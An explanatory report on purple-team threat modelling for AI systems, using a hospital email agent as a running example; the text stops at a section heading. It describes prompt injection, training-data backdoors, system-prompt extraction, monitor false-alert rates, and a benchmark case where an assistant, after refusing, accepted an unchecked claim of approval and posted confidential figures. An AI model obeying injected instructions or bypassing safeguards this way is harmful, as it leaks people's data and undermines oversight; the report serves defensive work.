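# Purple-team threat modelling for AI systems: assessing risk from attack knowledge, defensive capability and legal duties together

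## Threat modelling and the red, blue and purple teams

In purple-team threat modelling, the people who attack an AI system, the people who defend it and the people who answer for its legal duties assess its risk together. Their assessment informs the decision whether to release or use the system, and with which safeguards. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter on a model's output or a rule that a member of staff must approve every payment. A provider, in EU law the body that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, decides whether to release it. A deployer, which uses the system in its own work, decides whether to adopt it and what to give it access to.

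Purple-team threat modelling combines two practices from computer security. In threat modelling, people examine a description of a system to work out how it could come to harm. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together. The combined method adds people responsible for legal duties.

### The four questions

A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what could go wrong, who could cause it, and what its owners will do about it. Most threat-modelling techniques used in industry rest on four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant, developed between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains the wording of each question and asks people not to rephrase them.

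Shostack begins with the question "What are we working on?" An early version used "you" instead of "we", which sounded like a consultant addressing a client. He chose "working on" because a team that asks what it is building tends to analyse the whole product, including parts that nobody plans to change. Teams usually answer with a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves between the parts of a system, though Shostack accepts any picture that gets people to agree on what they have in front of them. For AI, the picture has to include more than the model. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats the whole system as deployed as the practical unit of assessment. If a hospital wants an AI assistant to read referral letters, look up patients' records and book appointments, the diagram would show the model, its standing instructions, the records it can search,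 the booking tool and the staff who act on its output. It would also show the attack surface, meaning all the points at which someone can influence the system or take something from it, including every incoming letter.

The question "What can go wrong?" deliberately avoids the word "threat", because technical staff argue over what counts as one and executives may not connect the technical details with the losses they worry about. Developers often find this question harder than the drawing. *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* (Yun, 2026) describes a course at the Black Hat security conference where developers were comfortable at the whiteboard, but some could get stuck after writing down two well-known web attacks. The security specialists then took over. This is an anecdote, and Yun works for the firm that sells the course, but it describes the gap that a red team is supposed to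 fill.

To answer "What are we going to do about it?", the team decides whether to mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack chose this wording over "How are we going to fix that?" because the best answer may be to drop a feature. In his example, a team stops collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up because they are a burden to protect and the company never uses them again. The hospital could likewise decide that its assistant will book appointments without searching records. Other pressures also affect the decision. In Yun's account, a manager with a busy release schedule may postpone a security engineer's fix.

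The question "Did we do a good job?" started as a mechanical check on whether the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had filed them as tasks. It grew to cover whether anyone had fixed the problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, changed the wording to a "good enough" job to help organisations that are just starting. Shostack sees a drawback, because it is hard to know what "good enough" might be and the long view suffers. For a release decision, though, somebody has to settle what "good enough" means before signing.

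A deployer usually answers all four questions with less information than a provider. Shostack, in a separate paper from the University of Washington, notes that analysts who did not help create a system differ from its creators in their skills, options and access to information. The hospital, for instance, can restrict what the assistant can access but may be unable to retrain the model.

### The vocabulary of risk

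People from different professions need a common vocabulary to compare the answers. The most convenient one comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first five definitions below follow the 2012 edition of NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, and the last follows NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk*.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
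| Asset | Anything the organisation values, including intangible things such as its reputation | Patient records, appointment slots, patients' trust |
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could do harm through the system | A stranger sends a letter with hidden instructions to disclose records |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that a source of threats could exploit | The assistant cannot reliably tell text to read from instructions to follow |
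| Likelihood | The chance, over a stated period, that the event happens and causes harm | The chance that such a letter arrives this year and gets records out |
| Impact | The size of the harm, whoever suffers it | Exposed patients, lost staff time, penalties |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place | What is left after the hospital limits the assistant to one patient's record per letter |

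The attack in the table is a prompt injection, which places instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user.

NIST describes risk as typically a function of impact and likelihood. Assessors estimate likelihood in three steps. First, they estimate the chance that someone will start the attack, based on an adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. Then they estimate the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. Finally, they combine the two, for which NIST prescribes no formula. The likelihood estimate accounts for the safeguards already in place and how well they work, so assessors cannot complete it from knowledge of the attack alone.

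The NIST guide counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat, as well as attacks. The hospital's assistant, for example, could send a record to the wrong clinic with no attacker involved. The guide also says that an assessment is valid for a limited time, because systems, threats and surroundings change. According to NIST, an organisation can use an assessment to decide not only whether to authorise a system but also whether to change how it works for a limited time, for example until it has dealt with a newly found vulnerability.

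### Where the colours come from

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game called Kriegsspiel in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar groups called "tiger teams".

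A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A blue team defends a system by preventing, detecting and responding to attacks. NIST's glossary entry *White Team* describes the red team as mock attackers and the blue team as an enterprise's actual defenders, with a white team to referee the engagement and keep score. Each side in such a contest has a reason to be secretive, because the red team will find the next round harder if it explains its methods, and the blue team helps its opponent if it shows where its alarms are.

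Red teaming spread to AI quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it narrowed in the process, from questioning the assumptions behind a whole project to hunting for flaws in individual models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a study that compared red teaming of generative AI with red teaming in cybersecurity and found the AI version fragmented and without standard methods. The study recommended formal threat modelling, structured stages of work, and better communication with system owners and blue teams, so that findings lead to fixes. These recommendations cover most of purple-team threat modelling except its legal part.

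### What "purple" means

Writers on AI use "purple" in quite different senses, so a developer's statement that it has done purple teaming means little unless the reader knows which sense the developer intends.

In security departments, purple teaming is a live exercise. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes this form for financial firms that undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team tests live systems by imitating attackers identified from current intelligence. The red and blue teams may walk through an attack step by step, with the red team repeating each move and the blue team reporting which alerts it received, and then draw up countermeasures together. The guidance covers financial firms' systems in general, but nothing in the procedure rules out using it on systems that include AI.

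Machine-learning researchers also use "purple teaming" for an automated loop. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a process in which one model generates prompt injections and the developer retrains the target model on those that succeed, so that retraining takes the place of the blue team. Such a loop can work through thousands of attacks, but it changes only the model and leaves the surrounding permissions, alarms and staff procedures as they were.

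Purple teaming can also be a permanent role. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) proposes a set of roles for groups that build machine-learning models, adapted from a "colour wheel" for information security. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it and a blue team finds defences. Three mixed-colour teams share knowledge between these groups. The orange team teaches the builders what attackers do, and the green team builds the defences into the model and its data. The purple team studies each attack for ways to stop it and maintains a standard set of attacks for testing. If a fix would push the model below its performance target, the attack is recorded as a risk and sent to a review board. One person might fill a role alone in a small organisation, and members can belong to more than one team. The paper reports no experiment, so it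 provides no evidence that this division of labour makes models safer.

Later writers used the same team colours for different roles. *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (Abdali, He and colleagues, 2024) combines red, blue, green and purple teaming under the name "Chroma Teaming". Its green teaming looks for cases where apparently unsafe output has a good use, such as deliberately flawed code for teaching. This role has little to do with the green team of 2021. Its example of purple teaming is CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta's Purple Llama project that tests language models for insecure code. A developer can obtain a benchmark score without any defender taking part or repairing anything.

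Violet teaming adds social benefit to the aims of purple teaming, from the design stage onwards. Titus and Russell (2023) argue for it in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* and credit the idea to Aviv Ovadya. They regard purple teaming as a purely technological assessment, and they are concerned with what people do "with, through, and because of" AI, which a test of the model alone would miss. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) tried violet teaming in a pilot workshop. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, they note that it can be a theoretical exercise about a technology that does not exist yet, while red, blue and purple teaming often include hands-on testing. Purple-team threat modelling lies between purple and violet teaming. It covers legal duties but leaves out most other policy questions, and it needs attacks that somebody has tried.

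The live exercise is the best basis for defining purple teaming when the aim is to decide on release or use. Purple teaming is then work in which red and blue teams share what they know so that each attack leads to a tested improvement in defence. An automated loop can do part of that work, and a standing purple role can organise it.

### Three borderline cases

If the hospital hires a red team that gets records out of the assistant, hands over a report and leaves, the exercise is only red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues say that an organisation has to track the findings, rank them by risk, put mitigations in place and verify that the fixes cause no new problems, and they call red teaming without these steps "performative". Threat modelling alone does not ensure that problems are fixed either. Shostack says it can be considered finished once the team has found the issues and is tracking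 them, and he does not count repair work as part of it, so that managers do not come to see it as slow and heavy. A hospital could therefore have a good threat model and an unrepaired assistant. The report becomes part of purple teaming when the blue team changes something because of it and someone tries the attack again.

A discussion with no real attack is harder to classify. The ECB counts a tabletop exercise, in which participants work through a scenario without attacking a real system, as one possible form of purple teaming, and values it because managers and other less technical people can join in. But in the ECB's scheme the discussion follows a secret attack on live systems, so the participants are reasoning from something that happened. If the hospital's staff only imagine a malicious letter, they learn which defences they trust and which they had forgotten, but not whether any of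 them works. That is useful threat modelling, and it becomes purple teaming when it draws on a test or leads to one. For a system that nobody has built yet, discussion may be the only option, and the people who rely on its conclusions should treat them as untested.

In the remaining case, the hospital tells its testers exactly how the safeguards work. This makes the test more demanding, but it becomes purple teaming only when the testers report their results and the hospital changes its defences in response. The testers are adaptive attackers, a term that covers both those who know the defence and those who change the attack after seeing how the system responds. Because machine learning and security researchers had been using "adaptive" differently, He and colleagues give the two types separate names. Staff who have been told to expect a malicious letter this week will look harder than usual,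 so their success in spotting it is a poor estimate of how they would do in an ordinary week. For this reason, the ECB says that purple teaming is not meant to replace the confidential red-team phase. An organisation that wants to measure detection needs to run the secret test before the joint work.

### The argument in five premises

Purple-team threat modelling is not a standardised method, and it has no single agreed text. People assemble it from parts such as Shostack's questions, NIST's vocabulary and exercises of the kind the ECB describes. Two organisations can both say they have done it after doing very different things, so its value depends on an argument about why the parts belong together. That argument has five premises:

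1. Attackers know routes to harm that designers miss, and can write them down usably.
2. The size of a risk depends on what defenders can stop, notice and undo.
3. Law changes what an organisation must do about a risk, beyond adding to its cost.
4. Judging attack, defence and law together leads to different decisions from judging them in turn.
5. Joint work produces fixes that hold.

Yun's stumped developers slightly support the first half of premise 1. The second half is a separate claim, since a red team can collect hundreds of alarming outputs that nobody can act on. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* sets a stricter standard, under which a red-team scenario becomes a finding when the testers show a feasible way to influence the system and connect the resulting behaviour to a failure of one of the system's objectives.

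Premise 2 is close to true by definition if one accepts NIST's account of likelihood. It is still unclear whether defenders can measure how well their safeguards work on AI systems, and whether those measurements are useful against an attacker who adapts.

The third premise is more contentious than it looks. NIST mentions legal sanctions as a possible source of long-term damage to an organisation, which puts them under impact, along with lost reputation. If law worked only in that way, a lawyer's part in the assessment could end with an estimate of the expected penalty. The premise holds only if some duties apply regardless of that estimate, such as a prohibition, or a step that an organisation must take even when it thinks the risk is small.

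The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Even if the first three are true, a relay of separate reports might be enough, in which the red team writes one, the blue team responds and the lawyers check the result. Joint sessions take up the time of scarce people, so they are justified only if the relay sometimes fails. The hospital offers a plausible example. Its blue team proposes to keep a copy of every letter and reply to help it notice attacks. The copies are a new store of patient data, which brings its own legal duties and gives an attacker something else to steal. In a relay, the lawyers would discover this at the end and send the plan back, or the hospital would go ahead with a risk that the red team never examined. Evidence is needed on whether such cases are common enough to justify joint sessions.

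There is also a specific reason to doubt premise 5. When adversaries notice a safeguard, they wait, pick a less protected target, spend more, or change their method, which NIST calls "threat shifting". A fix can therefore stop the recorded attack but fail against the next version. If the hospital tests its repair with only the original letter, and the assistant ignores it, the hospital has learned only that this letter no longer works.

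## What attackers know about an AI system and how to write it down

Premise 1 is that attackers know routes to harm that designers miss and can write them down in a usable form. This is harder to satisfy when a system has many entry points. Suppose the hospital lets its assistant read the inbox where referral letters arrive, search earlier correspondence and send replies. The assistant is then an agent, which is a program that repeatedly prompts a model, calls tools such as search or email based on the output, and returns the results to the model.

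### The attack surface of an agent

An attacker can start with the training data, long before the hospital buys the assistant. Developers gather data for large models from so many places that usually no single organisation controls all of it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Controlling a fairly small share of the data can be enough to plant a backdoor, such as a phrase that switches off the model's refusals, or to make the model summarise one topic wrongly. Training data can also leak, because models memorise some of it and attackers who already know part of a passage can extract more. If the hospital trained its assistant on old referral letters, those patients' details would be at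 risk.

An attacker who controls a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can do more. Anyone can alter an openly released model to remove its refusals. An attacker can also publish a model with a backdoor in it, and researchers have built backdoors that survive both the customer's own training and extra safety training. Customers often shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, and an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but produces harmful output once the customer shrinks it. Attackers who can only read an open model's weights also benefit, because attacks they develop on it sometimes work on closed models.

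The user typing the input may be the attacker. Some users try to get output that the provider has forbidden, which can harm people who have no connection with the system. Others try to extract the model's standing instructions. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of these instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community of security specialists, advises developers to assume that outsiders could discover these instructions and to keep passwords out of them, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

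When an assistant retrieves documents, its user can become the victim of an attack hidden in one of them. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades of attacks on databases, so a referral letter can carry a prompt injection. The attacker may use it to stop the assistant from working, make it give false answers, or make it send out any information it can see. Attackers can also target the index that the assistant uses to search documents. When several customers share a service, one may be able to infer things about another's documents even though the login controls work.

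A system's tools and permissions largely determine how much harm a successful attack can do. An assistant that only summarises letters can mislead a clerk, while one that can search records and send email can leak those records. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for functions, permissions or autonomy that a system has but does not need. When OWASP (2026) announced its latest list of risks, Michael Bargury of Zenity said that expert judgement and the record of real incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity supports the OWASP project and sells security for AI agents, so Bargury has a commercial interest in this claim.

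An attack can persist in the assistant's memory. If the assistant saves a false note from a malicious letter, the note can affect how the assistant handles other letters months after staff have deleted the original.

Suppliers provide models, datasets, plugins and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model). An attacker who tampers with one of these can reach every customer that installs it, and the harm depends on what the component has access to. The hospital could pay someone to read a plugin's source code, but nobody can audit a model's weights in the same way.

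Ordinary infrastructure means the servers, networks and staff accounts around the model. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can copy patients' records without querying the model. Someone who wants to do damage rather than steal can flood the assistant with requests until it stops responding or the hospital can't afford the bill.

### Catalogues of attacks

Teams can check their own list against several published catalogues. The oldest, STRIDE, dates from 1999, when Microsoft engineers named six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). A team goes through its data flow diagram and asks which of the six could happen at each point.

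MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of what attackers do to AI systems. ATLAS held 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That release also began to grade the evidence for each technique, using "feasible", for example, for one shown to work in a research setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase has since helped to develop, update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes a release every month. A threat model that cites ATLAS should therefore record which release it uses. MITRE also has an older and larger catalogue for ordinary infrastructure, ATT&CK, with 227 techniques against business systems alone, according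 to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

The NIST taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks by priority. The 2026 edition is the first in which OWASP weighed its experts' ranking against a large body of real incidents. The catalogues classify the same malicious letter differently:

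| Catalogue | Where a letter that gets records out belongs | What the catalogue misses |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Information disclosure; also elevation of privilege, because a stranger gains the use of the assistant's permissions | Harmful output that involves no break-in, such as false medical advice |
| ATLAS | Techniques for indirect prompt injection and for taking data out through an agent's tools | Accidents, and how much a leak matters to a particular organisation |
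| NIST taxonomy | A privacy attack by someone who controls a resource that the model reads | Failures without an attacker, weaknesses in ordinary software, and how much risk to accept |
| OWASP Top 10 | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, the top three risks | Who attacks, and with what access |

The letter falls under three OWASP headings because the list mixes routes, outcomes and design mistakes. This is fine in a checklist, but a team that counts headings will count one attack three times. The hospital would also need OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents.

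A catalogue can also help a blue team decide where to act. MITRE (2026) mapped threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, onto ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could close several attack routes at once.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) is a testing procedure with eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It is close to purple teaming because it includes remediation and OWASP emphasises working with defenders. No phase is specifically about legal duties, though a team could raise them during planning or impact assessment.

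### Whether red teams test what attackers would attack

Much of this attack surface lies outside the model, and two papers from 2025 argue that AI red teams neglect it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in cybersecurity. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms before the test, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI. Testing parts separately can also mislead, because safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, and controls around an insecure part can make the whole system secure.

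These figures cover published research, and companies may do more thorough work in private. Majumdar and colleagues make a similar but broader complaint that most testing is in English, that most AI experts overlook insiders, and that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and bounty schemes, and that making it fit cybersecurity practice would hold the work back while AI is changing rapidly. The NIST taxonomy contains a stronger reply. Many applications run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect all the applications that use it, and a single test of the model may find the fault for all of them. When a user asks for dangerous instructions, the model's answer may be most of the harm, so a test needs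 to examine little else. Even when testing cannot find every fault, it can make an attack take more effort than many attackers can manage.

Model-level tests find real faults, but they are a poor basis for a deployer's decision. Many weaknesses in models have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images that fool classifiers, and they have made little progress against them. So the hospital will usually have to respond by changing permissions or procedures, and only a test of the whole system can show whether that worked. Majumdar and colleagues propose testing both the model and the system at every stage from the first idea to retirement.

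### GreyZone

*GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark from the National University of Singapore, addresses part of the criticism. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues ran four automated red-teaming services, Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam, against ten open-source agent applications that others had built for practical use. These included a coding agent, an email agent, a shop, a bank assistant and a smart home. The researchers wrote 46 scenarios, each with a starting state, a security policy, a violation for the attacker to bring about, and limits on the attacker's role and access. A separate program checked the application's records for the violation, so a service could not score by claiming success.

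Each service tried each scenario three times, for a total of 552 runs. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of their 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam in 29 (21.0%). Together they broke 18 of the 46 scenarios. All four broke the same 12, and the best single service broke 15, so the other three added only three more. An organisation that wants wider coverage may gain more from adding a different kind of tester, such as people who know the business, than from adding another similar tool.

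Attack success varied widely between applications. Attackers got the email agent to send phishing messages in all 12 runs and to leak secrets from past emails in 11, but extracted values from its private knowledge base only once. They planted false entries in a company's shared knowledge base in 10 of 12 runs, but never corrupted the coding agent's memory. No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios for the bank assistant, the smart home and a tool for managing servers.

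Those zeros are weak evidence of safety. Zhou and colleagues say that a negative result means only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the conditions of the test. The sample is also small. Even if the twelve runs were independent, an attack that worked 22% of the time would fail in all of them about one time in twenty.

For premise 1, GreyZone is good evidence that attackers can find working routes through applications that were not built as test targets. It is weaker evidence that designers had missed those routes, because the researchers chose every goal in advance and the services only found ways to reach them. The researchers also added some of the policies for the experiment. The agents ran on two small models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with simulated versions of some outside services, so the rates may not apply to other systems.

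### Writing a threat statement

A blue team can do little with a finding such as "the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection". It needs to know who could do what, from where, and to whom. A threat statement with seven parts covers this. Here is one for the hospital's email agent:

| Part | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who would do this? | A criminal who sells personal data and has no link to the hospital |
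| Access | What can the actor reach? | The public referral address; no login and no view of the assistant's instructions |
| Resources | What skill, money and time does it take? | Ordinary email accounts, an automated attack tool and a few days; the actor can see replies and try again |
| Route | What happens, step by step? | The actor sends a referral with hidden instructions. The assistant reads it during normal work, searches earlier correspondence and includes what it finds in its reply |
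| Goal | What does the actor want? | Other patients' letters |
| Affected party | Who suffers? | The patients whose letters leak, then the hospital and its staff |
| Evidence | Why believe it, and how firmly? | In GreyZone, a similar attack on a different email agent worked in 11 of 12 runs; nobody has tried it on this assistant |

The statement is specific enough to disagree with. A blue-team member might point out that the assistant can reply only to addresses on an approved list, which would block the attack at its last step. A lawyer would look first at the affected party, which is missing from all the catalogues.

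To turn the statement into a test, the team has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Following GreyZone's practice, the hospital could put a letter from an invented patient in the mailbox and count the attack as successful only if details from that letter appear in a message to an outside address. The assistant's report that it sent something would not count, since a model can report an action that never took place.

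Writing the statement also shows a limit to the second half of premise 1, because attackers can describe a route usably but need help to describe the risk. A red team can usually fill in access, resources and route from its own work. It may have to guess at the actor unless someone supplies intelligence about real criminals, and it will often need the hospital's staff to say which patients would suffer most.

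### Static attackers, attackers who refine, and attackers who know the defence

The resources entry lists the criminal's ability to see replies and try again, which changes the threat considerably. A static attacker sends a prepared attack and does not follow up. Many benchmarks use static attackers because a fixed set of attacks is easy to run and compare.

Attackers can use each response from a system to plan their next attempt. Zhou and colleagues describe a test on a workplace platform in which the red-teaming tool Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee who wanted figures from a confidential memo. The employee had no access to the private agent that held the memo, but the group's shared assistant did. The assistant first refused and asked for proof of authorisation. Promptfoo then claimed that a manager had approved the request, and the assistant accepted this without checking. When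 Promptfoo directed it to the private agent, the assistant fetched all three confidential figures and posted them to the group. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded the system as safe. But the attack was unreliable. In the benchmark's scored runs, attacks in the same scenario succeeded once in twelve attempts, and Promptfoo failed all three times.

Some attackers know the defence in advance. They may have read about it, worked for the organisation or obtained the model's weights, and some also refine their attempts. Security researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, "black-box" if the attacker has almost none, and "grey-box" in between. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, because new defences often look strong until somebody tries an unforeseen attack.

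A tester who has been given the facts may still fail to use them. In GreyZone's bank scenario, Promptfoo's instructions stated that the assistant asks the user to confirm every payment. In the run that Zhou and colleagues describe, Promptfoo planted a note in an invoice, and the assistant chose the attacker as the payee, but the note did not address the confirmation step and the payment stopped there. A person with the same information might have thought of a way past it. Reports should therefore record how testers used their knowledge of a defence, as well as the fact that they had it.

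### What an attack success rate measures

GreyZone's 25.4% is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal under stated conditions. It does not measure the probability of harm, which also depends on how likely somebody is to attack. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed about ten times a day against a service that receives a thousand attempts a day.

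The rate also depends on what the testers count as success. GreyZone scored the banking test run as a failure, although a hurried customer might have pressed "confirm". For the coding agent, it counted a run as a success when the agent revealed one of four credentials. Safeguards outside the test, such as a mail filter that holds back suspicious replies, can stop an attack that the testers scored as successful.

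Attackers can often try more than once, and trying is cheap. Zhou and colleagues put the model costs of an average PyRIT run at between half a cent and two cents, and the services took one to two minutes on average. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% success rate, fifty tries all fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. That chance is 18% for ten tries and 87% for a hundred.

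Attempts are independent if the result of one gives no information about the next, but attacks on AI systems often don't meet this condition. A 2% average success rate could come from fifty hospitals, one always vulnerable and the rest never. Sending fifty identical letters to one randomly chosen hospital would then have a 2% chance of success, the same as sending one. GreyZone's results show this kind of clustering. Across all services, 134 of the 552 runs succeeded, or about 24%. If the runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, we would expect fewer than two of the 46 scenarios to have no success in twelve runs. In fact, all twelve runs failed in 28 scenarios, and all twelve succeeded in seven.

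An attacker who learns raises the figure instead. If the success rate rises from 2% to 4% halfway through the fifty tries, the chance of at least one success is about 78%. If a defender notices the early failures and blocks the sender after ten tries, the chance is 18%. The 64% is therefore mainly a warning that a low success rate per try can produce a high overall risk. A hospital that wants a better figure should ask its testers to attack the same system repeatedly, report the results for each scenario separately, and say whether they changed the attack between tries.

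### How instructions shape what a red team finds

Attack success rates also vary with the wording of the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. They ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words, and some never explained what would count as harmful.

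The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the responses, of which 20,812 were usable.

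Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad type of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower type and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. The differences were larger for physical harm against GLM-5.2, the largest target, where attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and about 5% with either of the more detailed versions. Feffer and colleagues think that explicit mentions of severe harms triggered the model's refusals, while vaguer requests did not. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7% without). The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model was the attacker or target.

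The findings on detail are firmer than those on examples and definitions because the researchers varied the level of detail themselves. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, and those originals differed in other ways too. The attackers were models, and people might respond differently to the same wording.

Even so, the choice of harm to look for mattered nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. A typical change of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what instructions the red team was given, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms it didn't test for. This limits the first half of premise 1. If the hospital asks its red team to look only for leaked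 records, it will probably learn little about false summaries that send patients to the wrong clinic, however skilled the attackers are. Its clinicians, defenders and lawyers therefore need a say in the instructions before the attacks begin.

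## What an organisation can prevent, notice and undo

A malicious letter does less damage if the hospital blocks the assistant's reply, or spots it within a minute, than if the hospital first hears about the leak from a patient. This is an example of premise 2, that the size of a risk depends on what defenders can stop, notice and undo. It is not yet known whether defenders can measure their own capability well enough to base a release decision on it.

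### Measuring a defence

Defensive capability has four measures: the share of attacks that defenders prevent, the share they notice, the time they take to respond, and how far they can reverse the harm. The hospital could measure all four, along with the two main drawbacks of safeguards, which are the legitimate work they block and the staff time they use.

| Measure | How the hospital could measure it | Common mistake |
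|---|---|---|
| Share prevented | Send 100 test letters and count how many fail to get an invented patient's details out | Counting blocked steps instead of failed attacks |
| Share noticed | Of the letters that succeed, count those that somebody investigates | Counting only the attacks that staff already know about |
| Time to respond | Time from the first harmful action until the harm stops | Starting the clock when someone opens the alert |
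| Reversibility | Practise restoring altered appointments and replacing stolen passwords | Assuming that a backup works because it exists |
| Legitimate work blocked | Run a month of ordinary letters through the safeguard and count those it stops | Testing the safeguard only on attacks |
| Staff time | Add up the hours that staff spend on alerts and approvals | Leaving out clerks and clinicians |

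The share of attacks that staff notice is hard to measure because the missed ones cannot be counted. If the hospital knows of three incidents and its staff spotted all three, it has learned almost nothing about its detection rate. It can avoid this problem by planting a known number of attacks, provided that the staff do not know about the test.

An organisation can have a safeguard without having shown that it works. Its inventory may accurately list a filter, a log and an approval step that nobody has ever tested by attacking them. OpenAI included this distinction in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Capabilities Reports assess whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and Safeguards Reports cover the design of the safeguards and the checks on their effectiveness. An internal group reviews both, assesses the residual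 risk and advises the company's leaders.

A system can also record an event without raising an alert that anyone reads, and testers have measured this gap in ordinary computer networks. The hospital's server may keep a copy of every reply the assistant sends. These copies will help an investigator afterwards, but they speed up the hospital's response only if something in them triggers an alert and a person or program acts on it.

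### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions. The hospital has 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are attacks. The monitor flags 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 normal sessions, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 84 hours finding nine attacks.

Catching the tenth attack as well would hardly change this workload. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about nine hours, because staff would see only about 100 false alerts alongside the 9 real ones. A buyer therefore needs to know a monitor's false-flag rate, as well as the share of attacks it catches, to judge whether staff could use it.

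Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not say whether the volume of warnings caused these mistakes. If the monitor flagged nine attacks out of ten and the hospital's reviewers wrongly dismissed a third of those alerts, the hospital would act on only six of the ten attacks.

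Developers reduce the load by reviewing in stages. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work in the summer of 2026, a simple scan for signs of internet access passed on 9.2 million, under 2%, and a Claude model reviewed those. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI says this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Reviewing in stages saves staff time, but a case that the first check misses never reaches the better one.

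### The main safeguards and what they assume

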